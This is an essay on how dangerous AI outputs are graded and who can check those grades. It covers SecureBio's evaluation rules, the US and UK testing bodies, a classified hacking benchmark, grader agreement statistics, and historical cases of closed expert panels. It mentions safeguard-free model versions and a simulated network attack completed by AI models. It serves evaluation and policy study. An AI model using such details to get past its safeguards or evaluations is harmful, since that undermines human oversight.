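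Export law was a large part of the difficulty. Scientific results can lose the EAR's exemption for fundamental research once somebody decides not to publish them. CTV News reported that withholding the details for security reasons would have triggered export controls and made it impossible to share them. The readers who most needed the details included officials in countries where the virus was circulating, so a channel limited to Americans would have defeated its purpose.

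By then the board also had new evidence. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, the authors had presented unpublished data and clarified their findings, and they had since revised both papers. One author explained that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways, not when it spread between them through the air. The board also heard new evidence about the virus in nature and received a classified security briefing.

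The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), dated 29–30 March, reports that the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific revision. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that redaction might damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse and that its benefits for surveillance would not come soon.

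Officially, the board changed its mind because the balance of risks and benefits had changed. But according to CTV News, one member said the board would have preferred to keep the redactions and had concluded that this wasn't feasible. Both accounts could be true, since members may have weighed the same evidence differently once they knew that redaction would also cut off legitimate researchers.

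Fouchier still could not publish after the reversal. In April, CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported that the Dutch government had used export-control law to stop him from submitting the revised paper to *Science*, a US journal. The US health secretary and the director of NIH had by then accepted the board's new advice, but they had no power over a Dutch export licence. The Dutch government granted the licence later that month, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

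At the March meeting, the same board reviewed revised papers and knew its own earlier verdict, so this was not a re-grading. It does show how far experts can differ when they have the full text and can question the authors. Board members disagreed even about the facts. The majority did not think Fouchier's viruses were both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air, while the minority thought they were probably as pathogenic as the original strain. The NSABB later conceded that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

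The board urged the government to build the missing channel quickly because it expected more papers of this kind. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, Michael Osterholm, a board member who objected to the outcome, wrote that the board had "just kicked the can down the road". Atanda and colleagues cite later critics who say the government has rarely consulted the board on difficult experiments, and the board stopped offering help with them after the dispute.

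### Can a hazard claim hide a bad grade?

The best argument for caution is that methods kept secret can still be published later. The board reversed its December recommendation within four months, but if the journals had printed the methods in December, a later vote to redact them would have been useless. Board members defended their first recommendation along these lines in January 2012, in an article that the National Academies reprinted. They considered the possible harm unusually large and thought the public could get most of the benefit from the basic result without the methods.

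Attackers read scientific journals. Atanda and colleagues cite al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, whose organisers drew on published research. The case is weaker evidence that such research is enough to make a weapon, because the programme never carried out its plans for large-scale release.

But delay also does harm, mainly to the accused. A developer under sanctions may lose customers every month that the answer stays secret. The argument that disclosure can't be undone also applies much more strongly to the answer than to facts about the grading, since an attacker gains nothing from learning, for example, that three virologists worked independently.

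The objection to caution is that the label "hazardous" can protect a weak or self-serving grade. A developer that ran a poor test can withhold the rubric, and an accuser with a poor case can withhold the answer. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that misused safety evidence, including Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Neither company claimed that its evidence was too dangerous to publish, but the cases show that a party with money at stake may hide bad results, and a respectable reason for secrecy would make that easier. The Forum's tiers make this worse because they restrict some material for commercial as well as safety reasons, and an outsider may not know which applies.

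Supporters of restricted disclosure can reply that an independent party can check the withheld material, which is the purpose of STREAM's outside statement. SecureBio goes further in its own assessments. A developer may ask it to redact confidential business information but can't remove unfavourable findings, and SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also publishes its own reports where disclosure is appropriate, so that a developer can't present the findings out of context. Some experts want extra openness for claims of safety, which would help against a developer that hides a weak test but not against an accuser.

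These replies are good but incomplete. SecureBio's rules bind only SecureBio, and a developer can ignore STREAM. An outside party may confirm that a rubric exists and matches its public description without anyone re-scoring the answer. If a government accuses a company, an institute run by that government is a poor choice of outside party to judge whether the secrecy is justified.

An outsider can learn something from what the accuser refuses to disclose. In the invented case, the accuser could keep the answer secret and still publish the graders' qualifications, whether they had seen one another's scores, and what they assumed a beginner could do alone. If it withheld those facts too, it would need a reason other than the answer's danger.

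## Who grades dangerous outputs now, and who can check them?

How much an outsider can learn about a grade depends mostly on who gave it. As of late 2026, developers grade their own models with help from experts they hire, and private evaluators such as SecureBio grade some models before release. A small testing centre in the US Commerce Department does similar work for the government. A June 2026 executive order gave final authority over grades for hacking ability to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence. In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI) grades models for the government.

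| Who grades | Who reads the outputs | Who learns the grades | Can anyone outside re-grade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their staff and hired experts | The public, usually in summary | Only if the developer hands over the outputs |
| SecureBio | Its own evaluators | The developer, as overall scores, and often the public | Not on the tasks it shares with nobody |
| US testing centre | Its staff and experts from other agencies | The government and developers, but no longer the public | Other agencies might, but outsiders have no known route |
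| NSA | Presumably only cleared officials | Developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The executive order provides no way to |
| UK AISI | Its own staff | The public, as headline results | Only if AISI shares its records |

### Developers and the experts they hire

A developer that grades its own model decides who reads the outputs and how much of the grading to publish. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.1 worked from the public evidence and still found specific things to question.

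One was an automated test in which Anthropic compared the model with people at designing RNA sequences. Anthropic told the people to spend no more than two to three hours. It gave the model up to two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The reviewers priced a million tokens at $50, the rate for another Anthropic model, and a suitable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At those prices, two to three hours of a scientist's time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, so the reviewers presumably counted the processor as well.

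The reviewers couldn't tell whether a bigger budget would have raised the model's score. If it would have, the test understated what the model can do. They asked Anthropic to publish how the score changes with the budget, or to justify the budget it chose. Readers of a public report can often identify a specific doubt like this one, but only the developer can settle it.

As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for its CB-2 threshold, which covers novel weapons, since 28 May 2026. Anthropic had let outsiders examine a nearly final version of the model for some other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but it disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks. So as far as the public knows, nobody has re-graded the experts' transcripts.

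At a minimum, the reviewers wanted an outside assessor to see all the unpublished data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cited SecureBio's work on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example. Such a review would be much better than reading the public report, but it would probably not be a re-grading, because an assessor who starts from Anthropic's file is likely to see the original scores first.

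They also wanted more automated tests, because expert grading is slow and developers may have less time for it as models improve. Automated scores are easier to check, since anyone with the answer key should get the same result. But an expert still has to write the key, which may be too sensitive to share.

### Private evaluators

An outside evaluator doesn't share the developer's incentive to grade mildly. SecureBio bases its published principles on AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI. The standard covers access to the model, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and protection of sensitive information.

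SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will use, and another without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. It discloses which versions it received, and says in its public report if it thinks its access was too limited to judge a risk. These disclosures help outsiders tell a weak model from one that merely refused to answer.

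SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes works unpaid, and it discloses which. It accepts no funding that depends on the result and does not let AI developers control its work. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions, though developers see the report before publication.

These rules guard well against a developer buying a favourable result, but less well against an evaluator softening its findings to keep its access to the next model. No one, including SecureBio, can require a company to return. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted outside evaluation, but their companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

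SecureBio's protections against cheating also make its grades harder to check. It keeps some tasks, called a holdout set, to itself. If a model does much worse on the holdout set than on tasks that others have seen, its developer may have trained it on those tasks, deliberately or by accident. SecureBio also gives developers only overall scores, so they can't work out which tasks to train their models on.

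A developer that disputes its score therefore can't find out which answers gained or lost points, and nobody outside SecureBio can re-grade the answers to the holdout tasks. The secrecy makes the test a better measure of the model, but SecureBio has to find its own mistakes, and it promises to publish corrections when it does.

### The US testing centre

The US government's centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump has told the government to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

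The centre tests models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often give the centre versions with weaker safeguards or none.

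The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so the centre can use secret knowledge of weapons to judge an answer, which a developer's own experts may be unable to do. But if a government expert uses classified facts to write the question or explain the grade, the developer's uncleared staff may be unable to read the result of a test on their own model.

The centre relies for expertise on TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a task force it chairs. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the task force, its members included experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories also joined, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part, according to NIST.

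TRAINS is probably the U.S. group best placed to re-grade a dangerous answer. Its members include agencies with nuclear, biological and hacking expertise, and many of their staff have clearances. A nuclear laboratory and the NIH could each score an answer without telling the other. However, NIST says the agencies' experts take part in evaluations and give feedback, which is not the same as re-grading. These experts all work for the government or its laboratories, which is a weakness if the government is the accuser.

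Outside experts could help, but many already have ties to the centre. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists SecureBio, RAND and METR, another organisation that tests AI models, among the centre's partners, some of which give it access to private tests. SecureBio also assesses models for developers. Anyone organising a second panel with no links to the centre or developers would quickly run short of experienced candidates, which is one reason some people propose using federally funded research centres instead.

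### The centre stops publishing

In June 2026, the White House told the centre to stop issuing public reports on models, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal (the story also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). Officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who advises the president on cybersecurity, gave the instruction and also told the centre to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre kept testing models for the government.

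The halt was supposed to last while officials carried out the new executive order. They finished the order's main product, a framework for reviewing models, at the start of August. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still wasn't publishing, and that Congress had been asking why since August.

The centre could easily stop publishing because publication had been voluntary, and outsiders had no right to demand that it continue. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

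Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, the news site The Information had reported a plan to move three senior officials there, under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

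Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that staff closer to the president might get more attention and money. The centre would benefit from both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's, and it has no permanent leader. One director lasted days in April, and his successor lasted a few months.

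The critics fear that political control will make grades too mild, but it could also make them too harsh. Anthropic quarrelled with the White House over Fable 5, in a dispute that involved the centre. A company in that position might suspect its grader of bias. When the centre published its assessments, outsiders could look for signs that it treated one company's model more harshly than another's, but they can no longer make that comparison.

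### What the UK institute publishes

Like the US centre, the UK institute tests models before launch, but it still publishes results. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed its hardest hacking test, a simulated attack on the network of a fictional research company. The institute had spent five months building and securing the test. GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

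AISI also disclosed that the network had no human defenders and that the models ran without their usual safeguards. These details let readers debate what the result means. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models behaved in new ways that suggested further abilities. A sceptic could reply, without seeing any of the models' output, that a network with nobody watching is easier to attack than a real one.

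Checking whether a model completed a simulated attack is also easier than judging how much an answer would help a beginner, because the network's records should show how far the model got. AISI's other claim, that the models carried out "original and experimental security research", is an expert judgement about novelty. Another expert would need a detailed record of the attack to re-grade that judgement, and the record could help a real attacker.

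New York State may soon have an official tester without ties to either national government. Daws (2026) reported in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* that the state opened a research centre in November 2026 at Binghamton, part of its public university system, with a remit to test advanced models independently. The centre would still need developers to give it their models, and its staff would need federal clearances to see a classified grade.

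### A classified test for hacking

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a grade that is secret by design. It concerns only a model's ability to hack, so it wouldn't apply to the answer about a weapon in the invented case. Section 3 of the text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the process:

- The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark for advanced hacking abilities, consulting White House officials and NIST. They also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
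- A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that description.
- The Director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the Director of CISA and others.
- The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the two sides select together.

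The wording leaves it unclear what the NSA Director determines. The sentence assigning "such a determination" to the Director directly follows the instruction to set the threshold, so it could mean that the Director decides where the threshold lies. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) takes it to mean that the Director decides whether a particular model crosses the threshold. If both readings are correct, the same official sets the threshold and applies it.

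The order gives developers no way to challenge an assessment. It provides for no appeal or second assessment, and it does not require officials to give reasons. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", and under a closing clause the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government. The older order on classified information does let people with authorised access challenge a decision to classify something. A cleared employee of the developer might be able to use that procedure to dispute the secrecy of the benchmark, but not the model's score.

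The developer can decline to take part, because the order rules out any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse.

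There are good reasons to classify the benchmark. Hickok, who opposes the arrangement, accepts that it stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also prevents developers from training models to pass it. These reasons do not clearly justify withholding the scores or the graders' identities and qualifications.

Hickok's more practical objection is that some of the people who build a model may lack the clearances needed to learn how it scored. A developer could then be told that its model is dangerous when only a few of its employees are allowed to know why. If none of them worked on the relevant part of the model, the company might be unable to tell whether the benchmark result reflected a real ability or an error in the test.

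### The withheld framework

The order left the details of the voluntary process to a framework that officials had 60 days to write. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed in August that they had finished on time, but the official gave no details of its contents. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the White House then discussed the framework with technology companies and that it would exempt cheaper "open" models.

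Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sued on 1 September. The group argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The order bans mandatory licensing, which counts against that claim on paper, but outsiders can't tell how the process works in practice without seeing the framework.

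The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that on 30 October the government still refused to release anything. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and claimed it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the government's list.

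| What the government withheld | Pages | Its stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | The privacy of presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice |
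| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same 2015 law, and confidential commercial information |

The commercial argument for withholding the messages is fairly strong. The government says it drew the list of trusted partners from customer lists that developers had supplied in confidence. The case for withholding all seven pages of the framework is harder to accept. A description of how a developer applies for review, or how long the review takes, would not obviously help a hacker.

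Before the refusal, a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy on different grounds, telling reporters that the government need not broadcast material just because it is unclassified. The remark, reported in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, suggests that at least some of the material was not a national security secret, though the spokesperson may have had other documents in mind. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of early November.

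The framework might give an accused developer what the executive order lacks, such as a second assessment or a way to contest the NSA's decision. Participating companies may know whether it does, but nobody else can see enough of the rule to dispute it.

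## How far can a grade from a small, closed panel be trusted?

Outsiders who can read neither the AI's answer nor the rule applied to it have to rely on the people who graded it. In the invented case, three experts gave the answer similar scores of 3, 3 and 4. Three scores for one answer can't show how reliable the experts are, because they might give almost every answer a 3 or a 4. To find out, someone has to compare their scores across many answers, including harmless ones.

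### Agreement beyond luck

Graders can agree often without being any good. Suppose two experts each sort 100 answers into "dangerous" and "harmless", and each calls 10 of them dangerous. Even if both picked their 10 at random, they would agree on about 82 answers, nearly all of them harmless. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for verdicts of this kind, takes out the agreement that luck would produce:

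kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If the two experts agree on 90 answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This is much lower than the 90% raw agreement, most of which is on answers both experts called harmless. Of the 15 answers that at least one expert called dangerous, they agreed on only five.

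Kappa in this simple form treats every disagreement alike, which is wasteful when graders use a scale, because a 3 and a 4 are closer than a 0 and a 4. For scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between graders + leftover variance)

Variance measures how widely scores spread. Some of it comes from differences between the answers, some from differences in the graders' strictness, and the rest from everything else, such as one grader's odd reaction to one answer. An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.80 means that differences between the answers account for 80% of the variance. Some versions of the ICC ignore strictness, so they are a poor choice when the rule has a fixed threshold.

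Both statistics depend on which answers the graders saw. A set that mixes obviously nonsensical answers with obviously dangerous ones produces a high ICC, even if the same graders would disagree on borderline cases. Parties are more likely to dispute borderline cases, so a good published figure may overstate how much graders would agree on the answer in dispute.

### Two panels with very different results

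In their FUSE study, Jin and colleagues compared an AI grader with human experts and also measured how well the experts agreed with one another. Three specialists in chemical and biological safety each scored 50 conversations for "defence", or how well a model held out against someone pushing for dangerous help. They also scored 50 answers for "harm", or how usable the dangerous content was. They worked separately, and their score sheets hid the model's name and the AI's score. Agreement, measured by the ICC for a single expert, was 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm. When the experts sorted the same items into three verdicts from safe to unsafe, kappa was 0.71 for defence and 0.68 for harm.

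One of the three experts was consistently stricter than the others. The experts' average scores on the 100-point harm scale were 46, 44 and 36. If a rule called an answer dangerous at 40 points, the strict expert's average would fall below the threshold and the other two above it. Strict marking made the answers look less dangerous on this scale because graders awarded points for harm. It made the models look worse on the defence scale, where graders awarded points for resisting. An accused developer that knew only that a panel marked strictly would need to see the scale to tell whether the strictness had helped or hurt it.

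The experts agreed least on "innovation", which in this study meant how far an answer went beyond public sources. One expert gave an average score of 9.8 out of 25, while the other two gave 4.4 and 4.1. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was 0.54 for innovation and 0.82 for the harm total. The developer in the invented case is disputing innovation when it says that the answer is all in the library. A panel could therefore report excellent agreement overall even if its members agreed much less on the part of the grade in dispute.

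Jin and colleagues compared how the AI grader and the experts ranked the items, and reported rank correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. The AI grader rated models as better defended than the experts did, by about 24 points, and answers as more harmful, by about 18 points. These gaps also varied with the type of item, so subtracting a constant would not correct the scores.

Experts in another field agreed much less. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then separately rated every response on eight five-point scales. The pooled ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation came from differences between the responses. The ICC for the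 severity of potential harm was 0.186. By the convention the researchers used, anything below 0.40 is poor.

The psychiatrists mostly understood the scales but disagreed about what a good response was. On the scale for whether a model stayed within proper limits, one of them gave 92% of the responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high mark required the model to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues doubted that more training would resolve such disagreements, because one of the psychiatrists would have to give up a defensible view of the job.

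The low ICC may not apply to weapons. In principle, a step in a procedure either works or doesn't, whereas one psychiatrist remarked that "there's no blood test for a good response". The three psychiatrists had all trained in the United States, and three people can't represent a whole profession. Their average ratings were between 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5. If most of the responses were similar in quality, the ICC would be low even with fairly careful raters.

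FUSE is closer in subject, but it may make a panel that grades secret answers look more reliable than it is. Three-quarters of the 200 questions behind its harm answers came from public tests of laboratory safety and protocols, so the experts often dealt with ordinary science. Judging uplift is also more like the psychiatrists' task than judging accuracy is. One of them said that each rater had to imagine who was receiving the response, and two raters might imagine different people. The FUSE figures are therefore probably a fair guide for accuracy but too optimistic for uplift.

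### How many graders are enough?

If single graders are unreliable, an organiser can average several. Their separate errors partly cancel, while the real differences between the answers remain. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the gain:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of graders and r is the reliability of one grader. For three graders at the psychiatrists' level, the formula gives (3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or about 0.525, the figure Jafari and colleagues reported for the average of all three. A panel would need 11 such graders to reach a reliability of 0.80.

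The table applies the formula to several starting points. It illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast for any real weapons panel.

| Reliability of one grader | Where the figure comes from | Average of three graders | Graders needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.186 | Psychiatrists rating severity of harm | 0.41 | 18 |
| 0.269 | Psychiatrists, all scales pooled | 0.52 | 11 |
| 0.50 | Invented middle case | 0.75 | 4 |
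| 0.85 | FUSE experts rating harm | 0.95 | 1 |

Three people are more than enough for a weapons panel if it is as reliable as the FUSE experts, but far too few if it is as unreliable as the psychiatrists. An organiser would struggle to find 11 virologists with clearances and a need to know. The secrecy rules therefore damage grades mainly where experts disagree.

The formula assumes that the graders are interchangeable and that their errors are unrelated. The psychiatrists broke the first assumption, since each had a settled standard of their own. Recruiting more people like them would produce a steadier average, but that average would mix incompatible standards and match none of them. The 3.3 in the invented case could have the same problem if two experts imagined the user as a student and the third imagined a specialist. A larger panel would not fix that, and the organiser would have to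 tell all the experts which user to imagine.

### Graders who share their mistakes

The assumption that graders make unrelated errors is even bigger, because experts with the same training can share a mistaken idea of what beginners can do. Colleagues may also have missed the same papers, and people who share an employer may be reluctant to contradict their managers.

A simple formula shows how much this costs. If n graders have errors of equal size, and any two graders' errors correlate at c, then averaging their scores reduces error only as much as this many independent graders would:

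effective number of graders = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Five graders count as five independent graders if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only 5 / 3, or about 1.7, if the correlation is 0.5. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, because at that correlation a thousand of them count as slightly less than two. Two graders with different backgrounds could therefore count for more than a thousand similar ones.

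The correlation here differs from the reliability in the Spearman-Brown formula, though both describe graders who tend to give similar scores. Reliability is useful if the graders agree because they have all seen what is really in the answer. Graders with correlated errors agree because they share a misconception, and a reader can't distinguish the two cases from a kappa or an ICC. If every grader on a panel wrongly thinks that a certain kind of answer is new, their agreement goes up. The facts about recruitment and affiliation on the STREAM checklist can therefore matter more to an outsider than the agreement statistic.

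An organiser could estimate the panel's shared errors by mixing in answers whose correct grades are known. This is feasible for accuracy, because the organiser can plant a known mistake. It is much harder for uplift, because someone would first have to establish how much an answer helped.

### What is a second panel worth?

Suppose 10% of the answers that reach a panel are dangerous, and the panel flags 90% of the dangerous answers and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. A flagged answer is therefore only 50% likely to be dangerous, even though the panel grades 90% of all answers correctly.

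Now a second panel of the same quality grades the 180 flagged answers. If its errors are independent of the first panel's, it flags 81 of the 90 dangerous answers and nine of the 90 harmless ones, so an answer that both panels flag is 90% likely to be dangerous. If the second panel copies the first, it flags all 180 again, and the probability that a flagged answer is dangerous stays at 50%.

| Second panel | Dangerous answers flagged twice | Harmless answers flagged twice | Chance that a twice-flagged answer is dangerous |
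|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Copies half the time, otherwise judges independently | about 86 | about 50 | 63% |
| Judges independently | 81 | 9 | 90% |

Real panels probably fall in the middle row. When graders know the first verdict or come from the same laboratory, a second opinion can lose most of its value even if nobody copies on purpose.

If the independent second panel calls a flagged answer harmless, the chance that the answer is dangerous falls back to the original 10%. An accuser who has grades from two such panels and mentions only the one that called the answer dangerous is overstating that chance as 50%.

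All of these figures depend on the starting estimate. An accuser who started at a 50% chance that the developer's answer was dangerous would be at 90% after one panel, and might see a second as a waste of time. The developer, starting from 10%, would see a second panel as essential. The grades alone can't show whose starting estimate was right, and a strong enough starting belief can also affect how people read the evidence.

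### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 and 2002, US intelligence agencies disagreed in secret about the danger posed by a metal tube, and official inquiries later examined how the wrong side prevailed. As when a closed panel grades an AI's answer, a few experts with security clearances judged evidence that almost nobody else could see.

In March 2001, US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and the agencies obtained samples from a seized shipment. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry, the CIA thought the tubes were most likely for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for a conventional 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq already made. Everyone agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges,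 but they disagreed about whether Iraq meant to use them that way.

The CIA then got a second opinion from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in conventional weapons. The center judged that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, and this made the CIA's analysts more confident. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rocket, which the tubes matched exactly. The Energy Department had published those dimensions in August 2001, in a report that the Army analysts said they never received. The Army analysts seemed like good candidates for a second panel because they had a different employer and specialty from the CIA's analysts, but they lacked a fact that would have changed the answer.

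In a joint estimate in October 2002, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme. The NSA and the agency that analyses satellite images agreed with them about the tubes, while the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Four of the six agencies therefore backed the centrifuge theory, but experts in intercepted messages and satellite pictures probably added little to a judgement about metal tubes.

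The agencies also shared an assumption, so their errors could be correlated even if no analyst copied another. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and they did not want to be fooled again. Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets therefore looked to some analysts like a cover story, and they took it as further support for the centrifuge theory. In September 2002, a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq's was based on. The agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

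After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after 1991, and they concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that a Senate committee reached the same view of the evidence the agencies already had before the war.

The Energy Department's dissent was on record, and the CIA told senior officials that the agencies disagreed. The dissent had so little effect partly because the department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, citing other purchases, the regrouping of nuclear scientists and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium. Only the State Department's bureau rejected that wider conclusion. According to the Arms Control Association, an Energy Department analyst later indicated to the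 commission that the department had been reluctant to oppose that conclusion. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements, but it found a working environment that discouraged scepticism.

The public heard much less about the disagreement. In September 2002, Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, said that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The Carnegie Endowment (2005) contrasted this with a New York Times report that her staff had learned months earlier that Energy Department experts thought the tubes were probably for small rockets. A listener could not have known that a second group of experts had examined the tubes and disagreed.

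The 2002 case shows that a well-qualified second opinion inside the secret system can be correct and still fail to stop an accusation. In the two-panel example, everyone who sees both verdicts revises the odds, but in 2002 many of the people who had to judge the accusation saw only one. A single case can't establish how often closed panels go wrong, especially one that became famous because of its consequences.

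### What outsiders cannot know

Defenders of closed panels can draw a different lesson from the tubes, because the people who got them right were cleared specialists. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* described the Energy Department as "the only consistent bright spot". Part of the department's argument relied on the maximum wall thickness for a particular centrifuge design. That number was still classified when the commission reported, so an outside engineer could not have made or checked the same argument.

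The point applies at least as strongly to an AI's answer about a weapon. A specialist with access to secret records may know that a plausible step fails, or that an odd-looking detail appears in no public source and would help an attacker. Uncleared graders would miss both. If the choice is between experts and independent people who don't know the subject, the experts should usually grade accuracy.

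But much of the evidence about the tubes could be assessed without nuclear secrets. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that it used the same aluminium in its rockets. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which had that declaration and did not answer to the US government, agreed with the Energy Department. The joint estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as suspiciously high. The Energy Department asked an American manufacturer to quote for tubes without the tight tolerances that Iraq wanted, and the quote was $19.27 a tube.

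A less expert second panel can also be more useful if it is more independent. Suppose the second panel in the earlier example consists of less specialised outsiders, who flag only 70% of dangerous answers and wrongly flag 30% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent of the first panel's, an answer that both panels flag is 70% likely to be dangerous, compared with 63% if the second panel consists of top experts who follow the first panel half the time. The advantage disappears if the outsiders are much less accurate, and a panel that guesses adds no information, however independent it is.

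People other than weapons specialists may be the best graders of uplift and novelty. A weapons scientist may be the best judge of whether a procedure would work, but may not have taught a beginner in 20 years. Someone who runs an undergraduate laboratory may know better what a student could manage alone, and a specialist librarian may know better what the student could find. Neither needs secret knowledge to make those judgements, though both would need permission to read the answer.

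## What happened when Anthropic disputed a US government finding?

In June 2026 Anthropic was in roughly the position of the accused developer in the invented case. The US government decided that the company's newest models threatened national security and, without publishing its evidence, issued an order that led Anthropic to switch them off. Anthropic had to answer a finding whose basis it could only partly see, and hardly anyone else could judge its answer. Unlike the invented case, the dispute was about hacking rather than weapons and didn't depend on a numerical grade.

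### Eighteen days of controls

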